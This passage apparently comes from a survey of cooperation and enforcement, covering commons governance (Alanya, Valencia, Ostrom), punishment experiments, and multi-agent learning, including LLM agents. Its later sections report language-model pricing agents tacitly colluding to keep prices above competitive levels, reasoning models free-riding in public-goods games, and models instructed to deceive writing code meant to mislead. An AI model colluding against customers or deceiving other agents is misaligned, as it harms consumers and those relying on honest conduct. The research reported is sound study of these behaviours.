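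Sharing evidence of the recovery created the same difficulty. In another test, nine agents still had unfinished jobs, and the researchers showed them a record of a successful request to A. When the agents also had the explanation of how A might recover, all nine Haiku agents chose A in all 24 groups. A completed six jobs and B completed none. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A had a two in three chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at B. The shared record still reduced the share of deadlines the Haiku agents missed from 30 percent to 19 percent, but the group could have completed two more jobs.

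More information could even slow the agents down when neither server had failed. When Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 chose A first, the ten whose requests A had rejected moved to B, and the eight still waiting returned to A. After three rounds they had finished 14 jobs, although the servers could have handled all 16 in two. Agents who did not see these counts finished sooner.

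As a remedy, Ezaki and colleagues tried giving each agent a number, with no instructions for using it. In some groups every agent got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Across all the groups, each number appeared equally often. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving agents different numbers spread the requests over both servers and increased the number of completed jobs, although the agents still chose each server about as often overall.

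For example, suppose nine agents each have a number from 1 to 9, and choose server B if it is 8 or 9 and server A otherwise. If they all have the same number, they all go to A seven times out of nine and complete six jobs, and all go to B the other two times and complete two. They average about 5.1 jobs. If each has a different number, seven go to A and two to B every time, and they complete eight jobs. The agents choose A equally often in both cases. Someone has to hand out the numbers, but does not need to know about the jobs or tell any agent which server to use.

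## Farmers and fishers who police a commons: enforced norms

The fishers of Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, also spread themselves out by drawing numbers. Unlike the AI agents at the two servers, a fisher who draws a poor number has good reason to take someone else's fishing spot. An enforced norm keeps the fishers in their own spots, and they monitor one another. Nobody meters or charges for their use of the sea.

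### Fishing places in Alanya

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers competed for the best spots off Alanya and sometimes fought over them. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the system they worked out over more than a decade. Each September they list everyone entitled to fish and all the usable sites, which are spaced so that one net does not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for a starting site. Until January, each boat moves one site east every day, and from then until May it moves one site west, so everyone has the same chance at the migrating fish. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 sites, according to the SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), and those who drew no site waited to be rotated in.

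Monitoring takes almost no extra effort under this rule. A fisher who has a good site for the day will arrive early and find anyone who has sneaked in ahead of him, so the person with the most to lose from a breach discovers it just by going to work. The others support him because they want the same protection when their turn comes. Ostrom reports that the few breaches were settled easily in the local coffeehouse, while the SES Library also mentions exclusion from later lotteries and occasional threats of violence.

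The fishers need to know where each boat should be on a given day, but not what anyone catches or earns. They do not try to limit the catch, which would be much harder to check. They leave a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local police, although it is not legally binding.

### Water turns in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared scarce river water under their own rules for centuries. In 1435, 84 of them met in a monastery to put the rules for two canals in writing. In a normal dry season, the water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes what his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next round.

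A farmer whose turn is near stays close to the canal, where he can see whether the farmer before him is taking too long. The farmer taking water would also notice if the waiting farmer opened his gate early. Ostrom calls this monitoring a by-product of each farmer's wish to make full use of his own turn.

The farmers also pay guards to patrol the canals and elect an official called a syndic to supervise them. The syndic must farm land on the canal himself. Disputes go to a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Syndics from the other canals question those involved in front of a crowd and decide at once.

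Books of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 200 cases a year involved taking water illegally. Since roughly 1,000 farmers each had about 25 chances a year to do so, the recorded rate of theft was about 0.8 percent. Even if three out of four thefts went unrecorded, the true rate was only about 3 percent.

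The fines were usually a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones, and in a drought the stolen water could be worth a great deal. Ostrom's explanation is that most farmers are willing to obey as long as most others do. Being caught stops the theft, damages the offender's reputation and shows him that other thieves are likely to be caught too. A heavy fine might only make a normally honest farmer resentful if he stole water during a bad week, so communities save severe penalties, such as banishment, for repeated offenses. This approach is very different from grim trigger, which Ostrom and her colleagues did not find in any of the cases they collected.

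A damaged reputation still matters only to farmers who care about the future. In Valencia the right to water is tied to the land, so a farmer can expect to have the same neighbors for as long as he farms there.

### Eight principles and the evidence for them

Ostrom compared communities that had managed a resource for generations with others that had failed. The successful ones had no specific rule in common, but she found that they tended to share eight broader "design principles". Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked these against 77 cases from later research and split three of the principles in two. In the table, a case counts in favor of a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it. The totals differ because many cases lacked information on some principles.

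| Principle | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Benefits are in proportion to contributions | 20 | 2 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Someone monitors use | 50 | 13 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| Penalties grow with the offense | 25 | 11 |
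| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| Local groups are part of larger ones | 34 | 17 |

The choice of monitor seems to matter more than having one. Of the 42 communities with monitors, 32 (76 percent) succeeded. Where the monitors were users or answered to users, 27 of 28 succeeded. In one forest in Nepal, for example, local households paid the guards and checked their work. In another, local authorities paid the guards, users had no say, and people were beginning to cut too much wood.

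These are correlations, and the cause can run the other way. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Cox and colleagues also had to rely on other researchers' descriptions of each case. Some critics consider the principles too rigid, particularly for herders whose territories overlap and shift. Others doubt that penalties are always necessary, citing villages in Zimbabwe where people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus.

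### Social pressure in Kenyan schools

Knowing who has not contributed helps only if the community can put pressure on that person. In western Kenya in the 1990s, parents paid for much of their local primary school through fees and public fundraising events called *harambees*. Schools could suspend but not expel the children of parents who did not pay, so the schools relied on embarrassing the parents. Ten of the 12 headmasters interviewed for *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya* (Miguel and Gugerty, 2004) regularly read out the names of late payers at meetings.

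Miguel and Gugerty argue that such pressure works better within an ethnic group, whose members depend on one another for help, land and friendship. They compared 84 schools by the ethnic makeup of their areas, which had changed little since the 1800s. Areas with average diversity raised about 20 percent less per pupil than areas with a single ethnic group. The shortfall came from the *harambees*, where everyone can see who gives, rather than from fees. The minutes of school committees in the more diverse areas also recorded 31 percent fewer threats of sanctions, but as much other business.

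Weaker support for schooling could explain both the lower funding and the smaller number of threats, as Miguel and Gugerty acknowledge. But parents in diverse areas bought as many textbooks for their own children as parents elsewhere did, which suggests that they valued education just as much. In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) tested several explanations with experimental games in Kampala, Uganda. They found no evidence that members of the same ethnic group had more similar tastes or were more altruistic toward one another, which makes social pressure a more plausible explanation.

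### Who pays for the punishment?

A farmer in Valencia who stops his neighbor from drawing water for too long protects his own supply. But most breaches of a norm hurt everyone a little, so a person who punishes one bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with the group. This makes punishment itself a public good, and someone who keeps the norm but leaves others to punish offenders is a second-order free-rider.

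Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied how people deal with this problem in an experiment published in 2000. Four students each received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number to a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every student, so the contributor lost 0.6, but if all four contributed everything, each earned 32. After seeing what the others had given, students could pay to reduce one another's earnings.

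Suppose a punishment persuades a free-rider to contribute 20 tokens in the next round. The other three players each gain 8 tokens, although only one of them paid to punish. Punishing in the last round cannot bring any later gain, so a purely selfish player would not do it. By backward induction, nobody should punish or contribute in any round.

The students punished anyway, mostly those who had contributed little. When groups stayed together for ten rounds, more than 80 percent of participants contributed everything in the last round. When they could not punish, more than half of the same people contributed nothing in the last round. Punishment also raised contributions when the groups changed every round, so punishers were not only trying to raise later contributions in their own group.

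One explanation is that people dislike unfairness enough to pay to reduce it. In Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, a player loses α units of satisfaction for each unit by which another player is ahead. With two players, spending 1 to take 3 from a cheat who is well ahead narrows the gap by 2, so punishing is worthwhile if α is more than one half. In larger groups, the free-rider problem returns. The model averages the gaps across the other players, so in a group of four, a lone punisher gets 2 closer to the cheat but falls 1 behind each of the two other cooperators. The average gap stays the same, and the punisher has lost the 1 spent. A dislike of unfairness can therefore support punishment more easily if several people share the cost.

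In 1986, Robert Axelrod proposed another answer, a metanorm, under which people also punish those who let an offense pass. In his simulations, a player who punished a defector lost 2 points, and the defector lost 9. Players copied the more successful strategies, and without a metanorm, those who never punished had an advantage because they kept those 2 points. With a metanorm, anyone who noticed a player ignoring a defection could punish that player by 9 points, so punishing the defector was the better choice if the chance of this was above 2/9, or about 22 percent. The norm then took hold, but when José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo reran the model for much longer in 2005, they found that it could still collapse.

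The FAO's *The role of decentralized punishment* explains that strategies in repeated games can prescribe the same punishment for any deviation by a player, including a failure to punish. A metanorm therefore doesn't need an endless series of further norms to enforce it. But players then have to see who failed to punish, which is often harder than seeing who committed the original offense.

Punishers may also earn a good reputation. Ostrom reports that people who catch offenders gain prestige as protectors of the commons. In experiments that Jillian Jordan and colleagues published in 2016, people trusted a stranger with more money if that stranger had paid to punish someone else's selfishness, and such punishers were in fact more trustworthy. Keeping watch can be useful even when a farmer catches nobody, because he learns whether the others are obeying the rules and whether he can safely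 do the same.

A group can also pool the cost of enforcement by paying for it in advance, as Valencia's farmers do with their guards. Karl Sigmund and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that this exposes second-order free-riders, who don't contribute to enforcement, even when nobody breaks the main rule, because everyone can see who has not paid. But the group has to keep paying when there is nothing to punish.

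### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Fehr and Gächter's participants could not talk to one another. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied talk and fines separately and together. Eight people divided their tokens between a shared resource and a safe investment. The group would earn most by putting 36 tokens into the resource, an average of 4.5 each. In the Nash equilibrium, each person would put in 8, and the group would get about 40 percent of the possible gain.

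Some groups had 10 tokens per person and others had 25. The extra tokens made cheating more tempting. If the other seven kept to 4.5 each, a cheat with 10 tokens could nearly double its gain from the resource, while one with 25 could multiply it by two and a half. Groups with 10 tokens and no chance to talk achieved 37 percent of the maximum. When they could talk before every round, they achieved nearly 100 percent, although nothing enforced their promises and they saw only the group's total. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) gives these results for groups with 25 tokens:

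| Conditions | Share of maximum gain, before the cost of fines |
|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Fines only | 39% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% |
| Group agreed on its own rules and fines | 93% |
| Group was offered this choice but did not agree | 56% |

In the groups that could only fine, the cost of the fines wiped out the gains. Some people who had been fined also took "blind revenge" on low users of the resource, whom they suspected of fining them. Groups that had one discussion first still achieved 69 percent after costs. The four groups that agreed on their own rules broke them only 4 percent of the time. Six groups are too few to show that choosing the rules caused this success, since groups that can reach an agreement may also be better at keeping one. But the result fits the field evidence, in which users often write the rules they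 enforce. By talking, people learned how much restraint was best for the group, which they could not learn from fines alone.

### Punishing the wrong people

People in some places often take revenge on cooperators. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a game like Fehr and Gächter's in 16 cities. A player could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. With punishment available, participants contributed on average 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston but only 5.7 in Athens. The difference arose partly because participants in some cities punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Punishing such people was more common in countries where surveys found weaker civic norms and less trust in the rule of law. Where it was common enough, allowing punishment did not raise contributions at all.

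People can also punish a cooperator by mistake. Ostrom gives an example with two herders and an outside agency. Each herder earns 10 if both restrain their grazing and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. The agency fines overgrazers 2 but judges each herder correctly only 70 percent of the time. If his neighbor shows restraint, a herder then averages 9.4 by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both therefore overgraze, and each averages −1.4 after fines, which is worse than the 0 he would earn without the agency. To prevent this, the agency must be right more than 75 percent of the time.

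In a 2012 experiment, Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner tested the effect of errors with human players. Groups of three played for 50 rounds, and each person contributed either everything or nothing. In one version, the record wrongly showed a contribution as missing 10 percent of the time. Even if all three always contributed, at least one contribution would be wrongly shown as missing in 27 percent of rounds. When the record was accurate, stronger punishment led to higher earnings after costs. When it contained errors, punishment that took 3 from the target for each 1 the punisher spent left groups worse off than they were without punishment. Doubling its strength raised cooperation, but only enough to bring earnings back to about the level without punishment.

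Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found in 2010 that people remained very willing to punish when they were unsure who was guilty, even if their information about others' contributions was worthless.

Small first penalties, as in Valencia, limit the harm from such errors. Suppose a group imposes a severe penalty only after two bad records in a row. If the record is wrong about a contributor 10 percent of the time, someone who always contributes faces the severe penalty in about one round in 100, rather than one in ten. Someone who always cheats avoids it only in the first round, though someone who cheats every other round may often escape. The farmer waiting at the next gate also has an advantage over the players in these experiments, because he sees what his neighbor does and may know why.

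### Language models with a shared resource

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim (2024) to test whether language models can manage a commons by talking. In one version, five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each month's fishing, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. The agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, but if they take 12 each, they empty the lake in the third month. Most of the 15 models tested failed to keep their resource going for a year, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The models did worse when they could not talk, and better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

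GovSim has no punishment. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) studied it in a public goods game where language models choose each round between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and a group without these sanctions. In an earlier experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, about a third of the human participants chose the group with sanctions at first, but nearly all had joined it by the end. Some conventional language models also reached and sustained high cooperation. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, did much worse and often became free-riders.

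In both studies, the agents knew how their actions affected their payoffs. Farmers and fishers seldom know this exactly, so Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did not tell their agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Each agent chose how hard to fish, saw its own results and those of a few others, and could give up some of its own payoff to punish another. The agents then proposed norms in ordinary language and voted for one to follow in the next round. Runs lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved.

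Too much restraint could be as harmful as too little. When fish were plentiful, smaller models told to begin with an altruistic attitude sometimes caught so little that an agent starved. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on cautious norms and lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, partly because it kept adjusting how much fishing its norms allowed. But when fish grew back slowly, the larger models lasted longer if they began altruistic.

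Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the information about other agents' results, or both. With neither, groups lasted 16 rounds on average. With only the information about others, they lasted about 18, and with only the vote, 27. Groups that began with a selfish attitude lasted 38 rounds with only the vote, longer than when they also saw others' results, perhaps because agents who saw the results copied whoever had caught the most. The researchers did not remove punishment from the language models' game, so it is unclear how much punishment helped. In a simpler simulation of agents following fixed rules, cooperation declined quickly once punishment stopped.

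DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, so its success seems to conflict with the poor results of the o1 series. Perhaps an agent that knows the exact payoffs can work out that free-riding benefits it, while one that has to learn from a shrinking stock of fish is more likely to notice the damage. Neither study tested this, and the two games differ in many other ways. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

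## Learning programs that can or cannot see one another's parameters

A farmer in Valencia could see what his neighbor did at the gate, but he had to guess how the neighbor would respond to a theft. If the neighbor were a computer program, the farmer could work out the response from its policy parameters. Most learning programs cannot inspect one another's parameters. They observe only the others' actions and their own rewards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they usually learn to defect.

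### Why independent learners usually defect

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that when several programs learn by trial and error at once, each faces an environment that keeps changing because the other learners are part of it.

Suppose A cooperates with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, whatever happened before. With payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, A averages

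1 − *p* + 2*q*.

A always earns more by lowering *p*, and B by lowering *q*, so both drift toward permanent defection. Programs that remember the last round could learn tit-for-tat instead, but they rarely do. At the start both play more or less at random, so B's next move does not depend on A's last one, and cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 with nothing in return. Once both have learned to defect, neither gains by trying something else.

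In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of such learners with a δ of 0.96. The learners' average score, converted to the payoffs used here, was 1.02 per round, barely more than permanent defection yields. Grim trigger needs a δ of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation in this game, so cooperative equilibria existed but the learners failed to find them.

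### Q-learners that find cooperation

Some independent learners do better. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry is the total discounted payoff it expects from taking a certain action in a certain situation. After every move, the program corrects the entry it used:

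new estimate = old estimate + step size × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate).

The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would, although nobody told them to collude and they had no meetings like those of the lysine producers. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), they also learned something resembling punishment, responding to a price cut with low prices that gradually rose again over several periods.

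Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out conditions under which this must happen in a simpler game. Their programs remember one round and start out defecting in every situation. They end up playing win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a defection with only one round of mutual defection. Such a short punishment deters only if

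δ > deviation gain / loss per round from punishment.

With payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, both amounts are 1 and no δ is high enough, so the result does not apply to the game used so far. If a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 3, δ must exceed 0.5.

The programs must also start with optimistic estimates. If δ is 0.8, permanent defection is worth 5 and permanent cooperation 10. The initial estimate for cooperating must then be between 5 and about 7.2 after a round of mutual defection, and between 7.2 and 10 after a round of mutual cooperation. For example, these estimates could be 6 and 9, and the estimates for defecting could be slightly higher, at 7 and 9.5.

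At first both programs defect and earn 1 per round, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 toward 5. When it drops below 6, both try cooperating. In the next round they defect again, because they still rate defecting after mutual cooperation at 9.5. They then alternate between cooperation and defection, which earns them less than that estimate, so the estimate falls. Once it is below 9, both keep cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started at 4, they would never have tried cooperating.

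In this example the two programs always switch together because the proof assumes that they share a single table. Neither program inspects the other's parameters, but the parameters are identical, a condition two rival firms could hardly rely on. Bertrand and colleagues call this the main limitation of their analysis, but they cite simulations where Q-learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time. When programs also try random actions, cooperation remains very likely if the step size is small and random actions are rare. In simulations where 20 percent of a program's choices were the action it rated lower, cooperation never emerged.

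### Language models that set prices

Critics doubted that Q-learning would raise prices in real markets, since it requires long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but was not told how demand worked.

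Prices ended above the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The firms earned almost as much as a monopolist when the instructions stressed profit. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents' notes often warned against price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a price that was higher by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

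The theory of repeated games predicts that such prices depend on patience and monitoring. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents based on the DeepSeek-R1 model. They varied patience by telling agents to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods, and monitoring by restricting their access to competitors' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
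|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory, although it does not explain why three sellers charged more than two sellers did. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly changed the price. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow, so a difference in ability may not protect customers the way a difference in patience does.

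In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs eventually drove prices close to cost, though some needed millions of periods. The main exception was a method called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when two copies competed.

Language models could cooperate or compete on price, depending on what they saw. Agents that set a price every period and saw the full record of both firms' prices kept prices so high that customers got only 15 percent of the gains from trade. Customers got 95 percent when the agents saw summaries of their own results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods. In a market with differentiated products, hiding the rival's price removed roughly half of the increase over the competitive price, and so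 did summarizing the history. There were only five runs of each version and their results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Hiding prices is not a reliable remedy. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the rival kept charging them. The agent priced below the rival in about three quarters of the last 100 periods and took 71 percent of the profit in those periods. Agents that keep prices high can also be easy to undercut. A standard learning program that could see a language model's high prices stayed slightly below them and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

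Field evidence is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised margins at German gas stations only where several competitors used it. This fits the simulations, but the researchers could not see what the software was doing.

### Rules that ignore others' payoffs

None of these programs has access to the others' payoffs. Game theorists call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and the others' actions, but not on the other players' payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has a single equilibrium.

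A change in B's payoffs can move the equilibrium and so require A to behave differently, but A's rule still responds to the same behavior by B in the same way. The theorem covers rules that adjust each player's strategy smoothly, without randomness or memory of earlier play. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that rules with some randomness and a short memory can avoid this limitation. The theorem also does not prevent convergence in the prisoner's dilemma, where simple learners easily reach the one-shot equilibrium of mutual defection.

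In 2014 Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao gave a rule that reaches efficient outcomes although each agent sees only its own payoffs, not even the others' actions. An agent is either settled or searching. A settled agent repeats its action, apart from very rare experiments, as long as its payoff stays the same. If the payoff changes, the agent usually starts searching, which means choosing at random. After each choice, it settles on that action with probability

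ε^(1 − *u*),

where ε is a small number and *u* is the payoff it has just received, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Agents therefore settle much more readily on high payoffs than on low ones.

Suppose we divide the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 4 and set ε to 0.01. If two searching agents happen to cooperate, each has *u* = 0.5 and a 10 percent chance of settling, so the chance that both settle is 1 percent. After mutual defection, that chance is only 0.1 percent. If one defects alone, it is about 0.3 percent, because the agent that got 0 is very unlikely to accept it. As ε shrinks, these differences grow, and the agents spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff. The theorem requires that no group of agents be beyond the influence of the rest.

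Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so the rule works only if agents follow it even when they could do better by breaking it. Suppose B follows the rule and A defects. B will sometimes settle on cooperating for a payoff of 0 and keep cooperating for a very long time. If B settles on defecting, A can cooperate for one round, which changes B's payoff and usually makes B search again. With a small ε, A gets nearly 3 per round and B gets nearly 0. The rule therefore suits a designer who controls all the agents, such as the turbines in a wind farm, better than rivals who each choose their own software.

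### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

The learners that learned to defect treated each other as fixed. In 2017 Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which a program accounts for how its behavior will change what the other program learns.

Let *a* and *b* be the policy parameters of A and B, and let V and W be their payoffs, both of which depend on *a* and *b*. A naive learner B changes its parameters in the direction that raises W, by

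Δ*b* = η × ∂W/∂*b*,

where η is B's step size. A naive A would try to raise V at the current *b*. With LOLA, A tries to raise its payoff after B's next step, V(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*). If the step is small, this is approximately

V + Δ*b* × ∂V/∂*b*.

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to *a*, treating ∂V/∂*b* as fixed. A then changes its parameters in proportion to

∂V/∂*a* + η × ∂V/∂*b* × ∂²W/∂*a*∂*b*.

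The naive learner uses only the term before the plus sign. The rest measures how much a change in *a* will affect B's learning, and how much A benefits from that.

A small example shows what the extra term does. Suppose B cooperates with probability *b*. A copies B's last move with probability *a* and otherwise defects, so A cooperates in a fraction *ab* of rounds. Ignoring discounting, the average payoffs are

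V = 1 − *ab* + 2*b* and W = 1 − *b* + 2*ab*.

Let *a* and *b* both be 0.5. When A copies B more often, A cooperates more without an immediate return, so ∂V/∂*a* is −0.5 and a naive A copies less. But the more A copies, the more B gains by cooperating. If B's learning rate η is 0.5, the extra term is 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5. The total is then +1, so A copies more and B starts learning to cooperate. If η is only 0.1, the extra term is 0.3, which is too small to offset the −0.5, and A still moves toward defection.

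To calculate the extra term, A needs to know B's parameters, how B's payoff changes with both programs' parameters, and B's step size. This is far more than grim trigger requires, but the programs do not have to settle on a cooperative strategy in advance.

With exact calculations, two LOLA programs averaged 1.94 per round over 50 training runs, and 81 percent of the outcomes were consistent with tit-for-tat. When they had to estimate the effects from sampled games, the average fell to 1.83. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner:

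| | B is naive | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A is naive** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **A uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

Whichever method B uses, A earns more with LOLA, so the choice between learning methods is not a social dilemma, although the game itself is. A more elaborate program that modeled its partner as using LOLA gained nothing by doing so, and it and its partner each earned slightly less than ordinary LOLA programs earn when paired with each other.

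### Doing without the parameters

Competing programs would seldom have access to each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues therefore had each program estimate them by finding the parameters that made the other's observed moves most likely. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color. LOLA programs took their own color about 80 percent of the time when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they had to estimate them.

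Part of the loss occurs because very different parameters can produce the same behavior in a neural network, and LOLA's steps depend on which parameters it assumes the other program has. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) replaces these steps with ones that depend on the other program's behavior rather than its parameters.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is a naive learner with a known step size. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false whenever two LOLA programs meet, since each models the other as a learner that isn't trying to influence it. *LOQA* (2024) instead assumes that the other program is more likely to choose actions with higher expected payoffs. A program can then influence its partner by changing those expected payoffs, which requires knowing the partner's payoffs but not its parameters.

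Newer methods replace access to the partner's parameters with a great deal of experience, which programs must gain before playing games that matter. In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues trained programs on long records that span many games, during which their partners go on learning. A move's effect on a partner's learning shows up later in the program's own rewards, so the program can learn from it. In 2026 Marissa Weis and colleagues, including Meulemans, dropped the separation between slow and fast learners. They trained programs against a varied set of partners, which taught the programs to adapt to a new partner within a single game. Such a program is open to extortion, but when two of them put pressure on each other, they tend to end up cooperating.

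### Programs that read each other's code

A program that can read its partner's code before acting does not have to learn how the partner responds. In the setting Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the programs then choose the actions. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different one.

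Suppose A and B both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a game played only once, so the players need no patience. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games. With some restrictions on the programs allowed, the players can reach any payoffs they could produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each gets at least the minimum the others can hold it to.

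*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls equilibria that rely on matching programs extremely fragile. If two programmers write the same idea slightly differently, their programs do not match and both defect.

One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed running the other program instead. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates outright and all the others copy it. With an ε of 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average.

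If B submits a program that cooperates with probability *x*, A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. B's average payoff is then

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*x*.

B does best by cooperating with certainty if ε is below one half. This matches the grim-trigger condition that δ be at least one half, because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game that continues with probability 1 − ε after each round, even though the players meet only once. Cooperation no longer depends on the wording of the code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs.

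The method fails with three players. If every program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the process may never end. Simulating one randomly chosen player does not always help, because a program that sees another player defect cannot tell whether that player is cheating or punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which the programs use to agree on how many simulated rounds there have been. They prove that without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

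### Language models that write the programs

For a long time, people had to write such programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could understand them. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes with strategies that involve chance.

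The researchers then had copies of the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its partner's code while running, and after every ten-round game the models saw the code they had faced and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some models simply to earn as much as possible, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

The models told to deceive were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead its reader, and they did not do much better than their partners. Models told to avoid deception lost only a moderate amount to the others, partly because they wrote defenses against the code they had seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs soon became simpler, relying less on reading code and more on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to what the other program has done.

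Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of all honest cooperators and of all deceivers were both stable. In the Coin Game, the models with no instructions about deception took over. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it, as in repeated games, which also have many equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) extends the approach to a foraging task, again using language models to interpret the code.

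### Exploitation and false copies

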